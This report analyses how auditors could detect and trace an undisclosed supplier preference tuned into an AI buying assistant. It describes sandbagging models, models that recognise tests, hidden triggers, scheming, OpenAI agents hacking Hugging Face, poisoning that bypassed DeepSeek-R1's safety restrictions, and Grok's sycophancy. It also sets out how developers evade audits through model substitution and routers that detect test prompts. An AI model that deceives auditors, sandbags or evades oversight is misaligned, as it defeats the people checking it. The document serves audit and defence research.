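False accusations matter more when few developers are dishonest. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 assistants on the market have a hidden preference, and that an audit flags 60% of these and 10% of the rest. It would then flag 30 assistants with a hidden preference and 95 without one, so only 24% of its accusations would be correct. For 90% to be correct, the audit could flag no more than about 1 in 285 of the assistants without a hidden preference. Nobody has shown that an open-ended investigation can meet that standard, and five models are far too few to test it.

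Matched controls do much better, because auditors can calculate and reduce their false alarm rate. At the usual 5% significance level, one test would flag about 48 of the 950 honest assistants. If the auditors repeat the test with new bids and accuse only assistants that fail both times, they would accuse two or three honest ones. If each test has 80% power, they would still catch 32 of the 50 dishonest assistants, so about 93% of their accusations would be correct. These figures assume that honest assistants are perfectly neutral, but a careless developer's assistant might really favour Supplier A and fail both tests.

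An open-ended search therefore works well with a matched test. Auditors can generate suspicions with any method, such as an agent or sparse autoencoders, even if it is unreliable, and report only those they confirm in a controlled test on fresh prompts. The blue team in the sandbagging game could not test its suspicions as cleanly because it could not compare a model with the original it came from, and a model that isn't sandbagging can score badly for many reasons.

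### Retraining a few parameters to expose a hidden behaviour

A controlled test needs prompts that reveal the preference, and the rare-trigger methods often fail to find any. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search for a trigger by measuring how easily a model learns the suspected behaviour. The method fine-tunes the model on blatant examples but updates only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the trainable parameters, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour under some hidden condition should need only a small change to show it everywhere, while the restricted training may not be enough to teach it to a model that lacks it.

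If e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a fraction p of its parameters, the measure is

$$R(p) = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)}.$$

Dividing by e(1), the result of training all the parameters, adjusts for some behaviours being harder to learn than others. Auditors compare R with its value for a similar model that they believe is clean, or for other behaviours that they believe the model lacks. The comparison between models fails if the fraction of parameters trained is too small for either model to learn anything, or so large that both learn the behaviour equally well.

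In the first tests, five small models misbehaved only when their system prompt implied that nobody would review the replies. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten black-box techniques could not distinguish these models from clean controls. After training limited to 5% of parameters, every model with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control did. When Kane and colleagues trained each model on all five behaviours without a control, four of the five almost fully recovered their own behaviour but not the others. The exception was the model that left long tasks unfinished, a behaviour that none of the five learned well from limited training.

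The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models, all with the stronger training against confession, from the clean model they were built from. The training examples showed behaviours related to the hidden ones, not the hidden ones themselves. For the model sceptical of AI laws, for instance, they showed an assistant dismissing safety checks inside AI companies. But Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, and the seven did not include the model with a secret loyalty to Russia.

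Two tests involved behaviours that nobody had planted for the experiment. Google's Gemma 3 tends to express distress after several rounds of conversation. It recovered this behaviour with 15% to 25% of the parameters trained, while two other companies' models did not. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run. With 5% of parameters trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which a large search by other researchers had failed to find in the model.

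For the buying assistant, auditors could write a few hundred recommendations that openly favour Supplier A, make copies that replace its name with each rival's, and see which version the assistant learns most easily. They would need the weights, or a fine-tuning service that lets them limit how many parameters change. They would also need to run the same test on a clean model, because any model might learn to praise a famous supplier faster than an obscure one.

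Kane and colleagues caution that they haven't measured how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or wrongly reports one, or compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. The method needs examples of the behaviour the auditors suspect, so it can't find a preference that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour, so the council might learn that the assistant has some hidden tendency to favour Supplier A, but not which contracts to check.

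### Are test models too easy or too hard?

Test models may be easier to audit than those of a developer seriously trying to hide its models' values. Most test models have a single behaviour added in one round of training. The UK red team was also not allowed to train its models against white-box detectors, a rule that a dishonest developer would ignore. Adversarial stress tests, in which researchers build models or inputs to beat a particular auditing method, have defeated both black-box and white-box methods.

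Other features make the games artificially hard. AuditBench's agent runs on a small model and stops after 25,000 tokens, while a professional team could work for months with better tools. The UK blue team couldn't compare the suspect models with their originals and ran out of time before a test that would probably have exposed Oak. The red team also trained the sandbagging directly into its models, so the models never had to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might leave evidence in its written reasoning. However, Taylor and colleagues point out that a malicious developer would use direct training, so this feature is realistic for the question of undisclosed value tuning.

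Most of the planted behaviours are also large enough to see in a single reply once the right situation arises, unlike a three-point tilt towards Supplier A. Success rates from these games therefore can't be used as the detection rate for an audit of the buying assistant.

Auditors who can fine-tune the assistant could measure a more relevant detection rate. Before the audit, a separate team would plant preferences for various suppliers, under various conditions, in copies of the assistant and mix them with unaltered copies. If the auditors found 19 out of 20 planted preferences, they could be fairly confident that their methods catch at least 75% of preferences like those. The rate would apply to this model and this audit team, and the number of false accusations would be known. Its relevance would still depend on whether the separate team is as good at hiding preferences as the developer.

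## What auditors are allowed to see, and whether they see the model in use

The methods described so far work only if auditors test the assistant that councils use. A developer can evade all of them by giving the auditors a neutral assistant and its customers a different one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call this model substitution. They studied companies that sell access to a named model through an API (an interface for sending it requests from other software) but save money by answering with a cheaper model. A developer who wants to favour Supplier A has a different motive but could use the same tricks.

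Several parts of the service can differ between the audit and real use:

- The developer can serve different weights, such as a copy fine-tuned to favour Supplier A.
- It can update the model after the audit and keep the name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this from substitution, because the provider considers it the same model throughout.
- It can change the system prompt.
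- It can use a router, a program that decides which of several models answers each request.
- It can change what surrounds the model. Filters block or edit replies, and retrieval adds documents to the prompt. If retrieval finds Supplier A's good references but never its bad ones, even a neutral model will tend to recommend Supplier A.

The setup a model runs in can greatly affect its behavior. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the setup used for ChatGPT.

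Routing helps a developer evade an audit only if the router treats auditors differently. If it sends a random share of requests to a model that favours Supplier A, the auditors' prompts reach that model as often as the councils' do, so the auditors measure the same preference. But Cai and colleagues also describe providers that compare each request with known test questions and send the matches to the genuine model. A router can also use the account name, payment details and network address, which the model may never receive. Auditors who examine the genuine model's weights would find nothing wrong, because the preference is in a different model and the router conceals it.

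### Hashes and hardware attestation

A cryptographic hash turns a file into a short fingerprint, and changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Auditors can publish the hash of the weights they tested without revealing the weights. A council that runs the assistant on its own computers can then check that it has the same file, but one that uses the developer's servers can't, because the developer could report the audited hash and run something else. The auditors also need to hash the system prompt, the router's rules, the filters and the retrieval settings, since a hash of the weights doesn't cover them.

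Hardware attestation could let the council check which model the developer's servers are running. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor, can sign a statement of which code and data it has loaded. The council's software could compare this statement with the audited hashes before it sends a tender. Cai and colleagues measured how much a trusted execution environment slowed a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor. Total output fell by about 15% with one request at a time, but only about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a commercial service runs.

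They consider this the most robust defence against substitution, but it requires the developer to adopt the technology and the council to trust the chip's manufacturer. It doesn't check anything that runs outside the protected environment, such as a filter that edits the replies afterwards. Attestation shows only that the council is using the audited model, which could itself contain a hidden trigger.

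### Comparing the replies

If the developer doesn't offer attestation, auditors can test whether two sources of text behave like the same model. One such test measures the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where x and x′ are replies from the known model, y and y′ are replies from the service, and k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If the sources are identical, replies from different sources match as often as replies from the same source, and the total is zero.

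Cai and colleagues tried this on a mixture of a Llama model and a compressed version that stores its weights less precisely. When a fifth of the replies came from the compressed version, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider. Comparing replies word for word is no better. Even with randomness turned off, none of the API services they tried exactly matched the researchers' own copy of the same model on 100 prompts, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

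The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens are more revealing, but a provider can stop supplying them or send the real ones only to users it suspects are auditors.

Newer tests are better at detecting when a provider substitutes another model for only some replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses the observation that an honest provider's settings make a whole batch of replies more or less likely under the claimed model, while a substitute's replies stay individually unusual whatever the settings. With a few hundred requests, it can detect substitution in 10% of replies. It raised no false alarms on 26 honest services, but with a sample that small, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 11%.

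These results may not apply to the buying assistant. A copy fine-tuned only to prefer Supplier A would write almost the same text as the original on most subjects, so it would probably be much harder to detect than a different model. The tests also need a trusted sample of the genuine model's behaviour. For a proprietary model, auditors could save the replies they collected during the audit and later compare them with replies from the council's account. *KBF* (2026) points out that a provider can recognise a fixed set of test questions and forward them to the genuine model, so the later comparison would need new prompts in the same style.

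### Repeating the measurement

Customers can also check whether the service changes over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature T, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses, the probability of picking the first of the two is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}},$$

where g is the gap between the scores the model gives them. With T at 0.01 and no gap, the model picks each half the time. If an update moves the gap by just 0.05, the model picks the first 99% of the time. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest black-box alternative, so a council could run it every day. An alarm reveals nothing about the new version's values, and harmless updates would set it off too, but it tells the auditors when to repeat the supplier comparisons. UK AISI, the country's AI Security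 Institute, similarly describes retesting after significant updates, new tools or fine-tuning.

Kaplan measures behaviour directly. To see how much his results vary when the model hasn't changed, he asked each of 40 model configurations the same questions twice. The share of replies without self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points between rounds. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the smallest real change he could detect was about 3 points in the steadiest configuration and 6.5 to 11 points in less steady ones. When he finds no change, he also reports how large a change he could have missed. Without that figure, a finding of "no drift" in an audit report is hard to interpret.

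Detecting a three-point change in the buying assistant takes about 4,400 comparisons per round if the auditors use new bids each time, as with the announced and unannounced tests. If they reuse the bids, they need only 1 − r times as many, where r is the correlation between the assistant's answers to the same comparison in the two rounds. If r is 0.5, they need about 2,200. But a developer who has seen the bids once can recognise them the second time.

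Kaplan also found that readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Swapping the suppliers' names should remove most of that variation, since a change of server is unlikely to favour one name. Repeated measurement is useful for catching changes after the audit. For example, Kaplan cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. However, repeated measurement can't reveal a preference that was already hidden in the first round.

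### Proofs about training data

A hash identifies the weights but not how the developer produced them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced "Proof-of-Training-Data", a protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. The developer commits to the random seed before training, so it can't choose a convenient one afterwards. Models also temporarily overfit to examples they have just seen, so the verifier can test whether training included a given example. These procedures caught every attack known from earlier work on proofs of learning.

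It is harder to show that the developer used no other data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a method by Jia and colleagues. The developer hands over checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and a record of the data used between them. The verifier repeats the training for some of the intervals between checkpoints and checks that it produces nearly the same weights. If the developer fine-tuned the assistant to favour Supplier A during one of 1,000 intervals, a verifier who repeats 50 at random has a 5% chance of picking that one. Repeating all of them means paying for the whole training run again. Checking every interval of only the final fine-tuning would be cheaper and more likely to succeed, but a developer may not want to hand over its checkpoints.

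In late 2023, *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* called research on such proofs "nascent" and noted that developers usually made general claims about their data that nobody could verify. If the proofs became practical, auditors could combine them with hashes and attestation to trace the council's replies to the weights, and the weights to the data. They would still have to work out whether training on the data would give the model a preference, which can be very hard when the examples look innocuous.

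### What each kind of access reveals

The table summarises what auditors can hope to learn about the four forms of concealment in earlier sections.

| Concealment | Black-box access | White-box access | Process access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values that depend on context | The preference, if the prompts include the right context | Whether the model learns the suspected preference unusually easily | Training formats and templates to use in test prompts |
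| Recognition of tests | Differences between announced and unannounced tests | Behaviour when steered towards "real use" | Whether training used prompts from earlier audits |
| Rare triggers | Very little, unless a prompt contains the trigger | Candidate trigger phrases, or prompts close in meaning to the trigger | Examples that contain the trigger, if the developer shares them |
| Traits carried by innocuous-looking data | The resulting preference, but not its source | The same preference, and a base model on which to retrain | Which model and prompt produced the data |

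More access is generally better, but white-box and process access don't replace black-box access. Of the types of access in the table, only an ordinary customer account shows what councils receive, with the router, filters and retrieval in place. An auditor who spends months examining the weights on a secure computer may never see any of these.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. White-box methods can show why a model behaves as it does, which gives auditors better grounds for predicting its behaviour on prompts they haven't tried. Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying the parts of a system separately. If the buying assistant seems neutral, auditors can't tell whether the model itself is neutral or the system is removing its praise for Supplier A with a filter that the developer may be able to switch off.

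### Objections on security and trade secrets

Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access will expose their models to theft and their methods to competitors. Attackers also target evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

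Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes between secrets in training data and secret algorithmic ideas. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can let evaluators read it on the developer's own machines and limit how much they copy. An algorithmic idea may fit in a few sentences that an evaluator can remember, which network controls can't prevent, so developers usually rely on confidentiality agreements. Apollo points out that financial auditors and chip manufacturers already handle secrets of comparable value.

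Some ways of protecting the developer make the audit easier to evade. Apollo suggests, for example, that evaluators send instructions for scoring the training data, and that the developer run them and return the scores. It also suggests that the developer share data only from an old training run. Both are reasonable ways to build trust with an honest developer, but an adversarial one could alter the scores or choose a run that had nothing to do with Supplier A.

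Evaluators also need to keep their unpublished test sets private, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If auditors run their tests on the developer's machines, the developer may be able to read the prompts and train the next version to recognise them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine technical safeguards for both sides in remote evaluations. A trusted execution environment could in principle hide the weights from the auditors and the prompts from the developer.

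### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. On 18 September it named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the work will include testing models and their safeguards, and assessing whether models pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

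Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it has started to give METR employee-like access and is also working with SecureBio. METR had some process access before that. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations:

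- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test its monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
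- Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

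These limits matter more for undisclosed value tuning than for most safety problems. If a developer tunes a model to favour Supplier A, somebody had to decide to do it, and that decision is more likely to appear in staff messages than in a safety report. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents help them no more than none.

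Working inside the company could also affect what the evaluators see. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. Models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Embedded evaluators therefore still need unannounced tests.

### Testing more than the final version

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for a shift away from testing only the finished model, because some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, many depend on the procedures and controls around the model, and the finished model may recognise a test. Apollo says that testing finished models could not have caught incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI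 models.

Apollo proposes assessing training runs to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Evaluators can miss scheming in a finished model if its reasoning is hard to interpret and it misbehaves only when it can get away with it. An earlier checkpoint might still show the tendency openly. Apollo is "very uncertain" how often this happens but thinks it likely enough to justify checking. Evaluators would test checkpoints, inspect the training data, and review a log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded.

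The same approach could help with the buying assistant. If one checkpoint picks Supplier A in 50% of matched comparisons and the next in 53%, auditors should look closely at the training data used between them. Apollo suggests piloting a similar exercise in which the developer shares only the data between two nearby checkpoints that behave differently. An adversarial developer could leave those checkpoints out. It could also add the preference after the last checkpoint it shares, so auditors would need to check that the final checkpoint's hash matches the weights in service.

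### Safety practices or values?

The published plans are mostly about safety. Apollo will test four claims at OpenAI, including that training did not reward subversion, which means working against the developer's intentions, and that models did not attempt it during internal use. All four could be true of an assistant that secretly favours Supplier A. The preference would not count as subversion, because the developer wants it.

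Accenture's alignment assessments and Transluce's review of tests for manipulation come closer to examining values. But both start from what the developer says it wants, and neither organisation has announced a search for hidden favouritism by the developer. METR's recent summary on Claude Opus 5.5 covers whether the model could speed up AI research and explicitly excludes alignment, according to Tom's Guide.

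Six AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, which asks developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess whether the controls work. Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), whose firm sells such assessments, objects that the accord does not define who may carry them out or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore satisfy it with assessments of very different rigour. The accord covers only controls on risk, so a company could presumably comply without anyone checking which suppliers its models favour. An audit law such as Illinois's would help the council only if it required auditors to examine what a model favours as well as how its developer manages risk.

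Auditors could cover values without inventing a new kind of assessment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. The buying assistant's developer could claim that no stage of training or configuration favoured any bidder, and that councils receive the audited weights, prompt and routing. An embedded evaluator with access to the training data, staff messages and live servers could check much of what these claims cover. A council could also make the claims a condition of its licence.

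## Tracing a hidden skew to policy, accident, insider or outsider

Once auditors have confirmed that the buying assistant favours Supplier A, the developer will probably say that it didn't know. That may well be true, because a skew like this has four main explanations:

- Policy: people with the authority to decide what the assistant favours chose the skew, or approved a change knowing that it would cause one.
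- Accident: the skew is a side effect of training or configuration, and nobody intended it.
- Insider: an employee acting alone introduced the skew without authorisation.
- Outsider: someone outside the company introduced it, most likely by planting examples in data that the company later used for training.

Policy and insider action are harder to tell apart when a company's leaders are responsible. Banerjee and Aarne count executives among the possible insiders, and warn that they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. A chief executive who orders staff to favour Supplier A is setting policy, but one who makes the change secretly and hides it from the board is better described as an insider. The difference would hardly matter to a council. A skew can also have more than one explanation. For example, if Supplier A bribes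 an engineer, both an outsider and an insider are responsible.

The table shows what auditors should expect to see under each explanation.

| Explanation | Selectivity | Timing | Records | Developer's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Usually sharp | After a business decision or a complaint from the top | Instructions and approvals, unless staff avoided writing them down | Little interest in the cause, and a fix only under pressure |
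| Accident | Usually broad, favouring a type of supplier | After a change made for other reasons | An approved change with a different purpose | An investigation, and a fix even if it is costly |
| Insider | Usually sharp | After one person's change, perhaps at an odd hour | A change from one account that skipped or misled the reviewers | Quick reversal, and consequences for the employee |
| Outsider | Fairly sharp, with some spillover | After new data arrived from outside | Properly approved training that included suspicious external data | Removal of the data, and a warning to other developers |

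The developer's reaction is the weakest of these four kinds of evidence, because a dishonest developer can react as an honest one would. Records are much stronger if staff made them before anyone knew about the skew.

The table leaves out motive because it doesn't help much in telling the four explanations apart. Supplier A gains from the skew under all of them, and could even be the outsider, with the developer as its victim. Outsiders can rarely reach the private data that developers use in the later stages of training. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that some developers train on users' ratings, so an attacker could prompt the model to give the desired replies and then give them a thumbs-up. Supplier A's staff could do this from ordinary accounts.

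Planting text on public websites is easier but less precise. Banerjee and Aarne call it "spray and pray" because the attacker can't control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. They report that it worked in 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions.

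### What selectivity can settle

Bayes' theorem combines how plausible each explanation was beforehand with how well it predicts the evidence:

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}.$$

The H's are the four explanations and E is the evidence. Suppose the auditors have found the skew towards Supplier A and think there is an 80% chance it is an accident. They then test eight rivals of similar size, region and reputation, and find that the assistant favours none of them.

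This result would be surprising if the skew were accidental, because a model that comes to favor one firm by accident will usually favor similar firms too. The example therefore gives the result a likelihood of 0.05 under accident. Someone trying to help Supplier A would normally target it alone, but training can spill over to its rivals, so the likelihood is 0.6 under both policy and insider. It is 0.4 under outsider because poisoning is less precise. All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has counted how often each explanation turns out to be right.

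| Explanation | Before the test | Likelihood of the result | Product | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 10% | 0.6 | 0.06 | 40% |
| Accident | 80% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 27% |
| Insider | 5% | 0.6 | 0.03 | 20% |
| Outsider | 5% | 0.4 | 0.02 | 13% |

The test has made an accident much less likely, but policy is still twice as likely as an insider. Testing 80 rivals instead of eight wouldn't change that ratio. An engineer who follows orders and an engineer who acts alone can produce the same weights, so investigators can distinguish policy from an insider only through records and testimony.

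Suppose the records then show that one engineer added the relevant training data at night and skipped the usual review. If the likelihood of finding this is 0.6 if an insider caused the skew, 0.1 if an outsider did, and 0.05 if it came from either policy or an accident, the probability of an insider rises from 20% to 72% and the probability of policy falls to 12%.

The result also depends on the probabilities the auditors start with. If they start with 96% for accident, 2% for policy and 1% each for insider and outsider, accident is still at 69% after the test with eight rivals. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about the cause even if they agree on every measurement.

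### Changes to Grok's prompt

Elon Musk's company xAI has had to explain several skews in its model Grok. Outsiders can check part of these explanations because xAI has made many of Grok's system prompts public.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Someone clearly wrote this on purpose, so the question was on whose behalf. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an xAI employee who had previously worked at OpenAI and had changed the prompt without asking anyone to confirm it. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

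eWeek adds that, according to Babuschkin, code reviewers had missed the change, and that the employee had seen negative posts on X, Musk's social network, and "thought it would help". If so, the change did not bypass review altogether. The employee's motive also makes the case hard to classify. Someone who guesses what the owner would like doesn't need an instruction, so even complete records would not contain one. The public prompt established what had changed, but only xAI's word supports the account of who changed it and why.

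On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, made at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck thought someone had hard-coded the answer and made it appear far more often than intended. If she is right, the public noticed the change only because its trigger was too broad.

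The timing of the change does little to show whether it was company policy or an insider's own act. The hour might suggest an employee avoiding colleagues. But the US had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees, and Musk was posting about the subject himself, which would fit either an order from the top or an employee who shared the owner's views.

xAI's explanation came nearly two days after the change. The company said that someone had circumvented its code review, and promised to publish Grok's prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that xAI did not say who was responsible and had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, and that somebody deleted many of the replies. Nor did xAI say what happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking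 about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. There may be good reasons not to name an employee in public, but an independent auditor could have checked the account in confidence.

The published prompts later became evidence of policy. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper's reporters recreated older versions of Grok by running it with the prompts xAI had used at different times, then asked each version 41 political questions. They found that some changes followed Musk's complaints. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts one case, in which Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer became "low fertility rates". A complaint from the owner,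 followed by a promised fix and a matching change, is good evidence of policy, and it could be found without access to xAI's internal records.

Even so, according to figures quoted by FlowingData (2025), by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly those on social issues such as abortion. A deliberate skew can therefore be inconsistent. If auditors find that the buying assistant also favours a few of Supplier A's rivals, that doesn't prove the skew was an accident.

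Observers can also classify the same incident differently. Chan attributes Grok's antisemitic comments of July 2025 to an unauthorised change to the system prompt. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed an outdated instruction that had been added to the prompt by mistake. xAI's account would make the incident an accident rather than the work of an insider.

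In November 2025, Grok claimed that Musk was fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that xAI appeared to be deleting the posts. Musk in effect blamed outsiders, though for manipulative prompts rather than poisoned data. His explanation fits badly with The Daily Beast's finding that many of the prompts were open-ended and that Grok seemed to praise Musk without being asked to.

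By then xAI or Musk had blamed employees, leftover text and users. Each explanation could be true. But unrelated accidents would not keep favouring Musk or his opinions, as the skews of February, May and November did. A shared cause is more plausible, though it need not be policy. Weak review and staff who want to please Musk could produce the same pattern. Reporters also watch Grok closely for Musk's influence, so they are more likely to notice skews in his favour than other skews.

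### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

Another case from July 2025 is the best evidence that a very selective skew can be an accident. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. In his video, according to Gizmodo, the words "Considering Elon Musk's views" appear while the model works. Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts before it answered "Israel". Howard found that it did not check Musk's opinion when asked about less sensitive topics.

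The programmer Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the result and obtained the system prompt and the search tool's instructions, neither of which mentioned Musk. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. The reasoning used for Supplier A would have made the result look deliberate, because Grok could have consulted anyone and consulted the owner of the company that made it.

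Rewording the question supported this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran a broader search and compared arguments from both sides. An instruction to follow Musk's opinions would probably have affected both versions of the question. The behaviour also varied between attempts. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

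xAI gave much the same explanation four days after Willison published his. It said that Grok reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, and searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". By 13 July it had already added a note to the prompt saying that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025).

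An accident seems the most likely cause, though this evidence doesn't completely rule out policy. Willison could read the prompt but not the training data, and xAI could have trained the model to defer to Musk. But Willison published his guess before xAI gave its explanation, so he wasn't just repeating it, and the result of the test with the altered wording fits both.

How to interpret the buying assistant's skew depends on who owns its developer. A model can probably identify its developer and may favour that company's interests without anyone having intended it. If Supplier A owns the developer, the likelihood that an accidental skew would favour Supplier A alone might be 0.3 instead of 0.05. With the original priors, accident then stays the leading explanation at 69%, and policy reaches only 17%. Selectivity is therefore the weakest evidence of a deliberate skew when the skew favours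 the developer's owner, even though that kind of favouritism most deserves suspicion.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive terms in a prompt could lead DeepSeek-R1 to write insecure code. The cause is harder to trace in this case because nobody outside DeepSeek has seen any relevant records. Some of the model's other behaviour looks deliberate. When asked to write code for Falun Gong, R1 sometimes drew up a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused in a single sentence. CrowdStrike ran the published weights without any filters that DeepSeek may use in its app, so the refusals must come from training. This kind of political control is probably policy, and the insecure code is probably an accidental result of it, as CrowdStrike suspects.

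An effect this small could still be deliberate. In a fictional attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe, Chinese operatives deliberately keep the rate of planted flaws within the normal range for AI-written software. An increase from 19% to 27% could be either a side effect or careful sabotage.

Auditors could test which of the two explanations is right. If R1 has learned to associate certain groups with something bad, it should also write worse travel plans or business letters for them. If someone trained it to sabotage software, only the code should be worse. CrowdStrike's follow-up experiment tested only code. When one request combined several sensitive terms, R1 produced a web application with severe security flaws every time, while its website for a football fan club had much milder ones. The two requests differed in more than the customer's name, so the second is not a matched control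 for the first.

The study also shows how an accusation can go further than the evidence. CrowdStrike had explicitly said that it couldn't determine the cause. The US congressman Darin LaHood, who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek's models from government devices, nevertheless said that the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". In the newsletter *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) considers LaHood's remarks not entirely justified from a technical point of view. Uren also suspects that CrowdStrike may have picked out its most striking results, since it gives the 27% rate for one very specific scenario and no rates for most of the others.

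Records that would help trace a skew to its source may well exist. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law requires AI companies to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, but foreign researchers can't read those explanations.

### How sure to be before accusing anyone

Auditors of the buying assistant need different evidence for claims of different strengths. With enough matched comparisons, they can be almost certain that the assistant favours Supplier A. After the test with eight rivals, they would assign a 73% probability that somebody intended the skew, 60% that somebody inside the company did, and 40% that it was company policy.

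Courts in many countries decide civil claims by asking what is more likely than not, and an accusation of policy, at 40%, would fail even that test. To raise the probability to 95%, the auditors would need evidence about 29 times as likely under policy as under the other three explanations combined. A written instruction from a director might be that strong, but another thousand comparisons of bids would only confirm what the auditors already know.

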